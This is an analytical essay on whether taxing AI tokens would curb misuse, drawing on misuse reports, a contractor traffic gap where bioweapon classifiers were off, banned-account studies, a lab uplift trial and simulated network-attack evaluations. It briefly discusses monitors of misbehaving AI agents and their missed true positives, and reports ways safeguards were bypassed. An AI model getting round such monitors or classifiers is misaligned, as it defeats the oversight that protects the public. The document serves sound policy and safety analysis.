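Reducing false alarms can also increase the number of misses. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has a second stage that removes false positives before staff look at the results. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that this stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discards most of the true positives. Those monitors look for misbehaving models rather than malicious users, but a misuse classifier faces the same trade-off, so a company that announces a lower flag rate needs to show that its filter still catches as much as before. For Fable 5, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

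People's reactions to a filter also affect the count. Someone who rephrases a blocked question 20 times may add 20 refusals, while someone who expects a refusal and uses an open model instead adds none.

### Why a flag rate is not a risk rate

Even a perfect count of malicious requests would not measure risk, because expected harm depends on who is asking, what they already know and whether the answer removes a real obstacle. A trained chemist asking about the last step of a synthesis is far more likely to kill someone than a teenager asking about nerve gas, but each request counts as one refusal.

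A refusal rate also counts the requests that the filter stopped, but the remaining danger comes mostly from the ones it let through. The rate could therefore rise while the danger falls, for instance if the company fixes a gap in its filter.

For a volume tax, the most important missing figure is the number of tokens that flagged requests would use. Suppose a filter flags one request in 2,000 and every ordinary request uses 1,000 tokens. If flagged requests are the same length, they use 0.05 per cent of tokens. If each would have started a million-token agent run, they would have used a third of all tokens. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, and because the filter cuts the request short, the company's billing records don't show how many tokens it would have used.

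A filter's flag rate can put an upper limit on the share of requests that are dangerous if we know what share of those the filter misses. If a filter flags 0.05 per cent of requests and catches half of the dangerous ones, at most 0.1 per cent of requests are dangerous. This supports the view that requests for help with weapons are a small minority. But the limit is loose, at a thousand times the rate of one in a million assumed in the earlier example, and it applies only to the kinds of danger the filter looks for.

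### The contractors without a filter

A much tighter figure comes from a mistake at Anthropic, which pays outside vendors to supply people who converse with its models and judge the answers. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so the company had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026.

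Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, about 2,700 each on average. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review the human side of the stored conversations and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers out of a model, and the remaining 62 came from neither source.

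Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes, and no clearly concerning misuse.

Dividing these counts by 133 million gives very low rates, but the counts are of transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges. A transcript is a whole conversation, which may contain many exchanges, each consisting of one message and its answer. Calculating a rate per transcript requires the number of transcripts, which depends on their average length. The last two columns of the table assume averages of 5 and 20 exchanges per transcript.

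| Flagged transcripts | Number | Per million exchanges | Per million transcripts, at 5 exchanges each | Per million transcripts, at 20 exchanges each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,197 | 9 | 45 | 180 |
| Without Anthropic's own teams | 440 | 3.3 | 17 | 66 |
| Without red-teaming either | 62 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Clearly concerning, among those that staff read | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rate in the top row may be too high, because the 133 million exchanges come from the vendors' workers and may not include conversations by Anthropic's own teams. The third row is the most useful. It works out to one flagged transcript per 2.1 million exchanges, or one in about 430,000 transcripts if conversations averaged five exchanges. At most one contractor in 800 produced any of the 62 flagged transcripts.

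The newer classifiers refuse 0.05 per cent of production traffic, or 500 per million, which is far above even the top row. Contractors may have asked about biology less often than customers do. Sonnet 5 was also reviewing past transcripts for high-risk ones, while a live filter has to decide immediately and is set with a margin for error. Two flag rates from the same company can therefore differ by a factor of 10 or more, and neither is a count of real misuse.

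### How far the contractor result carries

Contractors are less likely than the general public to misuse the model. They are paid to write to it, usually on a set task, and their employer knows who they are. They can also expect Anthropic to read what they write. Anyone who wanted a model without biology filters would also have needed to know that this one had none. Red-teaming, however, raises the flag rate, because it adds dangerous questions that the testers had a duty to ask.

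Many vendors had no screening that could have kept out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

That concession weakens the review. Someone plotting harm while working as a red-teamer would have left transcripts that looked just like a colleague's, and Anthropic's staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from that group. If none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been, by simple sampling theory at 95 per cent confidence. There is no sign that any existed, but the review could not have ruled them out.

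A bigger limitation is that the 133 million exchanges come from only 50,000 people, and would-be mass murderers are rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to build a biological weapon if a model would help. Even if contractors were just like everyone else, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none of the 50,000 was such a person. A service with 500 million users would have about 5,000 such people.

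The result also depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 detected dangerous transcripts. If it catches half of them, it would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one if there were five. If it catches only one in ten, it would miss all of them about a third of the time if there were ten. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is generous, because a careful plotter would disguise every conversation in the same way.

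In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without biology classifiers. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Thezvi thinks the more likely danger was that someone would copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

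Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The reasoning, as ai.rud.is summarises it, is that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi agrees that long use is more dangerous but objects that a plotter may be stuck on a single problem, which one conversation could solve. If he is right, the fact that the conversations were short is only weakly reassuring, and a tax on length would barely affect such a plotter.

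The review supports the claim that dangerous biology requests are rare, at least among people who could lose their jobs for making them. It doesn't show that no one else makes them. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's threat investigators found and stopped biological misuse by Claude users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists such misuse among seven areas of harm.

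Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps existed. thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry about this. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would consider it quite possible that they had found traffic on which the classifiers never ran. A published flag rate covers only the traffic that a filter scans, so it would not reveal gaps like this one.

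### What outside researchers can see

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies whose products they describe. Companies also publish broader reports on how people use their models, but the AI Observatory, a research project, criticises these reports for filtering out sensitive conversations. Companies may have good reasons to filter, such as protecting users' privacy, but a report that leaves out conversations about weapons or crime can't show how common they are, and a low share of harmful use in such a report may result from the filtering.

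In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude's users through a tool called Anthropic Insights. The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers chose the questions and could publish whatever they found, even if it embarrassed the company. Anthropic could review their work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules.

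The researchers wrote a list of questions, such as what task the user was working on, and Claude answered them for each conversation in a random sample. The software then grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude wrote a short description of each cluster. The researchers received the descriptions and the counts but never saw the conversations. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

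Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's usage policy. The company says it shared the vast majority of these, redacting only those that revealed how users had got around its safeguards. Its staff also checked the results for privacy and quality. They redacted or removed clusters covering 4.3 per cent of the conversations they reviewed for Stanford, 3.9 per cent for Oxford and 3 per cent for METR. These shares are small, but thousands of times larger than the rates in the contractor review. If the redactions included the most serious cases, the overall counts would hardly show it.

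The minimum cluster size is a more serious obstacle. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, so that nobody can identify a user. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample of 250,000 has a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the minimum were 20 conversations, a type of misuse would have to make up at least one conversation in 12,500 in that sample to appear as a cluster. A plotter who had hundreds of conversations from one account would still not appear, because the cluster would have too few accounts. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies, which would protect users better but make rare misuse even harder to see.

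Multiple-choice questions partly get around this. If every conversation must go into one of a few categories, a researcher can sometimes work out the size of a hidden category by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of a cluster of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29 per cent have medium, so the remaining conversation must have high frustration. A researcher could ask about danger in the same way, but the answer would be Claude's judgement, and the researcher would have no conversation to check it against.

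Anthropic warns that these judgements can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to run a separate classifier first and cluster only what it flags. The second approach would bring back all the problems of flag rates.

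The sample also leaves out much of the use that a token tax would cover. Anthropic excluded its Team and Enterprise customers, as well as the businesses and developers who buy tokens through its API. METR's sample came from Claude Code, a programming agent that can use far more tokens than an ordinary chat. But it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data, and someone planning a crime has good reason to refuse.

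## Misuse cases: who does serious harm and how much AI they use

When an AI company investigates an account for misuse, it can read the account's history to see what the user was trying to do, which a count of flagged requests doesn't show. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts in this way, all banned by Anthropic for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study comes closest to a survey of dangerous users, although it measures the variety of what they did rather than how many tokens they used.

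### How the study scored 832 accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to match each user's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so the group is small and selected. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, a period entirely within the study. Even if all 832 bans dated from those months, they would be about one in 1,700 of that total. The July edition lists another 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use of Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

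Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead so they would notice, for example, a beginner who builds a dangerous tool by accident, or someone who has written working malware but has no known victim. They warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

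Adding points is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but the total is a poor measure of expected harm, which is a product. Capping the score at 100 also hides how concentrated the harm is. The average score was 46.8, so even an account with thousands of times the average expected harm could score only a little over twice the average.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also saw more people asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, which used to be the work of a small, high-risk group. If the rise is real, risk became less concentrated among the accounts Anthropic studied, but this doesn't show how common such accounts are among all of Claude's users.

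### Variety is a weak guide to risk, and volume is unknown

The number of different techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, even though the scores rose. Skill made little difference either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

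One account group in the study scored the maximum of 100. It belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which the attackers broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. They stood out for the software they had built around Claude, which let it carry out long sequences of steps with little human direction. Guru and colleagues conclude that the type and number of techniques the riskiest users use often look ordinary.

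"Volume" here means the number of techniques, which may have little relation to the number of tokens. Someone who tries 30 techniques once each could use far fewer tokens than someone who repeats one technique against a thousand targets. The espionage group probably used a great many tokens, because its agent worked through several stages of each attack. The study gives no token count for any account, and no AI company appears to have published token use per banned account.

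The nearest substitute for usage volume is the product each person used. About 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, so these attackers probably used more tokens than the typical customer. But people who used only the chat service had about the same risk scores as those who used only the API or coding agents, with no statistically detectable difference. If product choice is a fair guide to volume, heavy users in this group were no more dangerous than light ones. It is a rough guide, because some people use chat heavily and others use a coding agent only once.

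The kind of help people asked for was a better sign of danger. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move deeper into a network after a break-in had an average risk score of 56.4, almost 10 points above the mean. No other technique predicted risk as well. A volume tax would charge these accounts the same rate as a company testing its own defences.

### Misuse that needs a lot of AI

Anthropic published a second set of cases on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic gives volumes for some of the operations, but in messages or exchanges rather than tokens.

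Attempts to copy Claude were by far the largest cases. A company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic forbids outsiders to do this without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. That is more than the 50,000 contractors in the previous section produced in eleven months. At the peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

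Google has published smaller figures. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning of Gemini, Google's model. The May edition reports that APT45, a state-linked hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known software flaws. The table combines these figures with Anthropic's, including those for two biology cases discussed below.

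| Who used the model | Purpose | Reported use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Copying Claude | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Copying Claude | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Copying Claude | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Copying Claude | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
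| A Chinese app studio | Dating fraud | About 2.36 million messages | Two weeks in April 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Copying Claude | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Unnamed | Copying Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given |
| APT45 | Research for hacking | Thousands of prompts | Not given |
| A bird flu researcher | Dual-use biology | Thousands of messages | Several weeks |
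| An orthopoxvirus researcher | Dual-use biology | One grant application | About an hour |

A volume tax would apply to the copying. Assuming each of Alibaba's exchanges used 5,000 tokens, they would total 755 billion tokens. At Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the tax would be about $378,000. This might discourage some copying, but Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so a copier could cut back without losing much. Copiers also tend to buy access from intermediaries who open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, so someone else might pay the tax.

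Anthropic and Google Threat Intelligence Group differ on how much danger the copying creates. Anthropic argues that a copied model loses Claude's safeguards and may become better at dangerous biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges barely mention them. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the risk falls mainly on the companies that develop models and sell access to them. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and it made the attributions itself. Much of the immediate harm is commercial. More serious harm would come later, if someone misused the copy, perhaps on a private computer where no token tax applies.

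Volume does help Anthropic detect copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which covers three earlier campaigns, says that the number, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use.

A volume tax would work better against the dating fraud, because each new victim requires more conversation. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that the profiles belonged to real people, but Claude ran about three quarters of them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 Claude profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 customers, with an average of up to 94 messages per customer. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per message, including the instructions and earlier conversation that the model has to reread, Cuban's ceiling would have cost the studio about $2,400, or 9 cents per customer. A tax of that size could make the least profitable victims not worth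 pursuing, but it would barely affect a business that earns several dollars per victim.

Espionage can also involve constant AI use. One group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. The group also ran 13 agents on a schedule to gather material from public websites. Another group, which Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

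Anthropic gives no token counts for either campaign. Suppose one of them used 10 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as each plot in the earlier worked example. The tax of $1 per million tokens from that example would then come to $10,000 instead of $10. A state intelligence service would be unlikely to abandon a campaign over that amount.

Criminals who attack many poorly defended targets might respond more to a tax. Anthropic points out that agents have lowered the cost of each attack, so targets that were once barely worth attacking are now profitable. A higher token price would make some of them unprofitable again. But most of the saving comes from replacing skilled labour, and a tax of a few cents or dollars per million tokens would offset very little of that saving.

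How much of the work AI does in an attack is also a poor predictor of the damage. In several of the most serious break-ins in the September report, a person directed every step. Automation lets an attacker reach more victims, but the harm to each depends on who they are and what the attacker takes.

### Misuse that needs very little

Two of Anthropic's five biology cases allow a rough comparison between volume of use and uplift, the additional harm a person can do with AI. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu viruses and their adaptation to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such requests on its better models, so the researcher had to use its weakest ones. The company judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help.

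In the other case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The bird flu researcher would probably have paid more under a volume tax, for less capable help. With 5,000 messages of 2,000 tokens each, that researcher's tax at Cuban's ceiling would be $5, compared with 50 cents for an hour's work that used a million tokens.

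These cases are weak evidence about weapons, because Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the orthopoxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic treats the work as dual-use because it could also help someone preserve or strengthen the traits that make a virus dangerous. Still, the comparison suggests that a short session with a strong model can provide more help than weeks with a weak one.

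The orthopoxvirus case also shows that an account's total usage can be misleading. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together sent tens of thousands of messages within days. The total alone would have suggested one very heavy user, but the grant application was an hour's work by one customer.

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model to design a system for the state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The system runs on local computers with its own AI models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted the design work but did not stop the surveillance. A token tax would at most have applied to the design work, and probably only through the subscription price.

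Propaganda operations are another test, because investigators can compare how much each one published with how many people it reached. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most drew little visible attention, and Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories of reach. Anthropic placed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in category four, although that operation used only one Claude account. It had a radio station that broadcast its material every day, and local news outlets and Telegram channels spread the material further.

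OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more campaigns, both probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the campaigns used ChatGPT. Most of the posts it found received little or no response, and it placed the activity in the lowest category of reach. In all these cases, access to an audience seems to have mattered more than how much text a model could write.

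### Stolen keys send the tax to the wrong person

Hackers who Anthropic suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole several API keys while breaking into companies. An API key is a code that lets software use a model and charges the tokens to the key owner's account. The hackers used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

If the thieves used 100 million tokens a day, Cuban's ceiling would have added about $1,050 to the bill over those three weeks. The victim would have received that bill, so the thieves would have had no reason to use less, however high the rate, until the victim noticed the charges or a spending limit stopped them.

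The use of stolen keys appears too often in the September report to be treated as an oddity. One French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another criminal's software switched automatically to a victim's keys as soon as it found them. Anthropic says stolen keys also have an established resale market, where dealers use up one key and replace it with the next.

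A tax would make those keys more valuable. At the average business price, a tax at Cuban's ceiling would raise the bill a thief avoids by nearly three quarters. The price of stolen access could rise too, giving thieves more reason to look for keys. Owners would have slightly more reason to protect their keys, although the bill they already risk from theft is a stronger reason.

Refunds complicate who would pay a tax on AI use when an account is stolen. Subscription Insider's *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage* (2026) reports that malware captured customers' active logins, which let someone else use up their Claude allowance. Anthropic refunded the unauthorised charges. If a government refunded the tax too, it would collect nothing from the misuse. If it didn't, either the customer or Anthropic would pay the tax.

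Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers avoid payment by exploiting free trials and cycling automatically through new accounts. A tax on the value of tokens, like the main rate in the House bill, might collect nothing on a free trial. A fixed charge per token could still apply, but the provider would have to pay it.

### Which cases come to light

Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. They include only misuse that this one company detected. Apart from one case of copying, none involved its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, so they also provide little evidence of what people would do with those models.

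A single company often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different stages of their work. One platform in Anthropic's biology cases automatically switched to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals with a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google is highly confident that they used AI to develop it, but does not think the model was Gemini. Google could examine the tool but did not know how many tokens it took to make.

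Heavy users are also more likely to be detected. Suppose each harmful request has a one in 10,000 chance of alerting an investigator. Someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 1 per cent chance of being detected, while someone who sends 100,000 is almost certain to be. Published cases could therefore consist mostly of heavy use even if most dangerous people used AI very little. The study of 832 accounts has a similar bias, because an account with a long history is more likely to provide enough detail for a score.

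If a company published token counts for banned accounts, they would exaggerate how much AI the misuse required, because they would include a lot of harmless work. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that malicious users most often use models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for armed drones, and eight of those accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

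## Experiments and forecasts: how much AI use a catastrophe would take

Researchers can count every token used in an experiment, whereas AI companies seldom publish token counts when they describe misuse. If the experiment includes a group without AI, it also shows how much the AI added. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on AI and biological risk and found a young field in which many studies were speculative or had weak or poorly explained methods. Since then, a non-profit has run a large laboratory trial, and a British government institute has had AI models attack simulated company networks.

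### Novices in a virus laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Most of the novices were undergraduates, and about half studied biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

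The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. They received goals rather than instructions and had to work out which materials to request. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out that the models helped a good deal.

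AI may have helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), where it also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered comparison.

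The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, all of which a real attempt would involve. A model might help with those parts either more or less than it did with the bench work.

### How much the novices used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Over the trial, individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. At Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the heaviest user would have owed 70 cents in tax. Two people left before using the models. If the other 75 had each matched the heaviest user, the group would have owed about $52.

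These totals may leave out the earlier conversation, which a model processes again with each new question and providers bill as input. Even if the true totals were ten times higher, the heaviest user would owe $7. By comparison, one person's time for the trial's 39 four-hour sessions would be worth $3,120 at $20 an hour.

Heavier users did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, people whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple relationship between how much people use AI and how well they do.

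The evidence is weak, because the interval includes both a strong effect in one direction and a moderate one in the other. Participants also chose how much to use the models. Someone who is struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit from heavier use. Randomly assigning people different token allowances would avoid this problem and come close to directly testing how a volume tax affects uplift.

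Participants' transcripts suggest why extra tokens might not have helped. In the DNA assembly task, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and asking the same model more questions would not necessarily have fixed these mistakes. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

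### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only in the trial's final weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon suggests a greater danger than the trial did. The two results are compatible, because the newer model is far more capable and a trained person may be able to use advice that a novice can't. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial of the 2026 models.

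If a better model makes fewer mistakes, a user may need fewer tokens to get a correct answer. Uplift could then rise while each plotter pays less tax.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking takes far more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

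AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the budget covers input, output and the model's reasoning. At Cuban's ceiling, a tax on all tokens would therefore be at most $50 per attempt. The last column of the table divides the tax on all ten attempts by the number that succeeded. It assumes every attempt used its full budget, so the true figures could be lower.

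| Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed | Most tax per attempt | Most tax per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | $50 | $167 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | $50 | $83 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | $50 | $167 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | $50 | $167 |

The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview halved the maximum tax an attacker would pay for one complete takeover of The Last Ones.

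Some difficult hacking tasks require much less AI use. In separate, narrower tests, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview still succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert about a working day or more. The tax on each attempt would be at most $1.25.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Some point out that GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, though not the newer version. But if two companies' models can complete the attack, an attacker has more than one supplier to choose from.

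### The tax, the bill and the damage

A flat tax can be large compared with what an attacker pays to use a model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives costs for individual hacking tasks, which are narrower than an attack on a whole network. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run that used all 50 million would owe $25 in tax at Cuban's ceiling, more than 40 per cent of what the most expensive run cost.

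The tax is so high relative to the bill because agents reread the same material many times, and much of it is billed as cheap cached input.

A full attempt on The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, would cost $68 at the average business price of 68 cents per million. The tax would raise that to $118. A model as strong as Mythos Preview probably costs more per token, so the tax would be a smaller part of the total.

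The damage from a real attack would be far larger than the tax. If taking over a company's network does $1 million of harm, an attempt with a 3 in 10 chance of success has an expected harm of $300,000, or 6,000 times the $50 tax. To match that harm, the tax would have to be $3,000 per million tokens, more than 4,000 times the average business price.

A real attack would probably be less likely to succeed than the one AISI simulated. The simulated attacker starts inside the network, faces no active defenders and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected harm would be $1,000, or 20 times the tax. The expected harm would equal the tax only if the chance fell to 1 in 20,000.

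### What a smaller token budget would prevent

A tax could still reduce harm if it made attackers use fewer tokens. In AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the first few million tokens raised it much more than the last few million.

AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If a tax made an attacker cut back from 50 million tokens to 40 million, the success rate would fall by 1.7 points, to about 28.3 per cent. A 20 per cent cut in token use would therefore reduce expected harm by about 6 per cent.

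The tokens this attacker gives up therefore carry less than a third of the average harm per token, so the worked tax example would overstate the benefit of taxing such an attack.

A tight enough limit on tokens would stop some attacks. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. But at Cuban's maximum tax rate, an attacker would pay only $20 in tax on the extra 40 million tokens, which is unlikely to deter anyone with a valuable target.

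AI progress also weakens the tax. McFadyen and colleagues compared models released over about a year and found that newer ones used significantly fewer output tokens on the hacking tasks they could solve. They also solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. The tax on any given attack therefore tends to fall over time, though the most ambitious attacks still use very large budgets.

Outside hacking, extra tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers graded with doctors' rubrics, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. If dangerous biological advice resembles medical advice, a plotter could get nearly all of the benefit while paying less than a cent in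 tax. If it resembles the exam, longer use would help, but the tax on 5 million tokens would still be only $2.50.

Feedback helps explain the difference. When McFadyen and colleagues let models try the exam questions repeatedly, the gain rose from 9 points to 25 if the models were told whether each answer was correct. A hacking agent gets such feedback from the target within seconds, for example when it tries a password. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn whether a step has failed, and a model can't shorten that wait by producing more text. This may be one reason the heaviest user in the laboratory trial needed only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while a single simulated attack could use 100 million.

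A volume tax would therefore charge someone who used AI to attack a small, undefended network about 70 times as much as someone who used it for eight weeks of help with virus work. A successful biological weapon could do a million times as much harm as the network attack.

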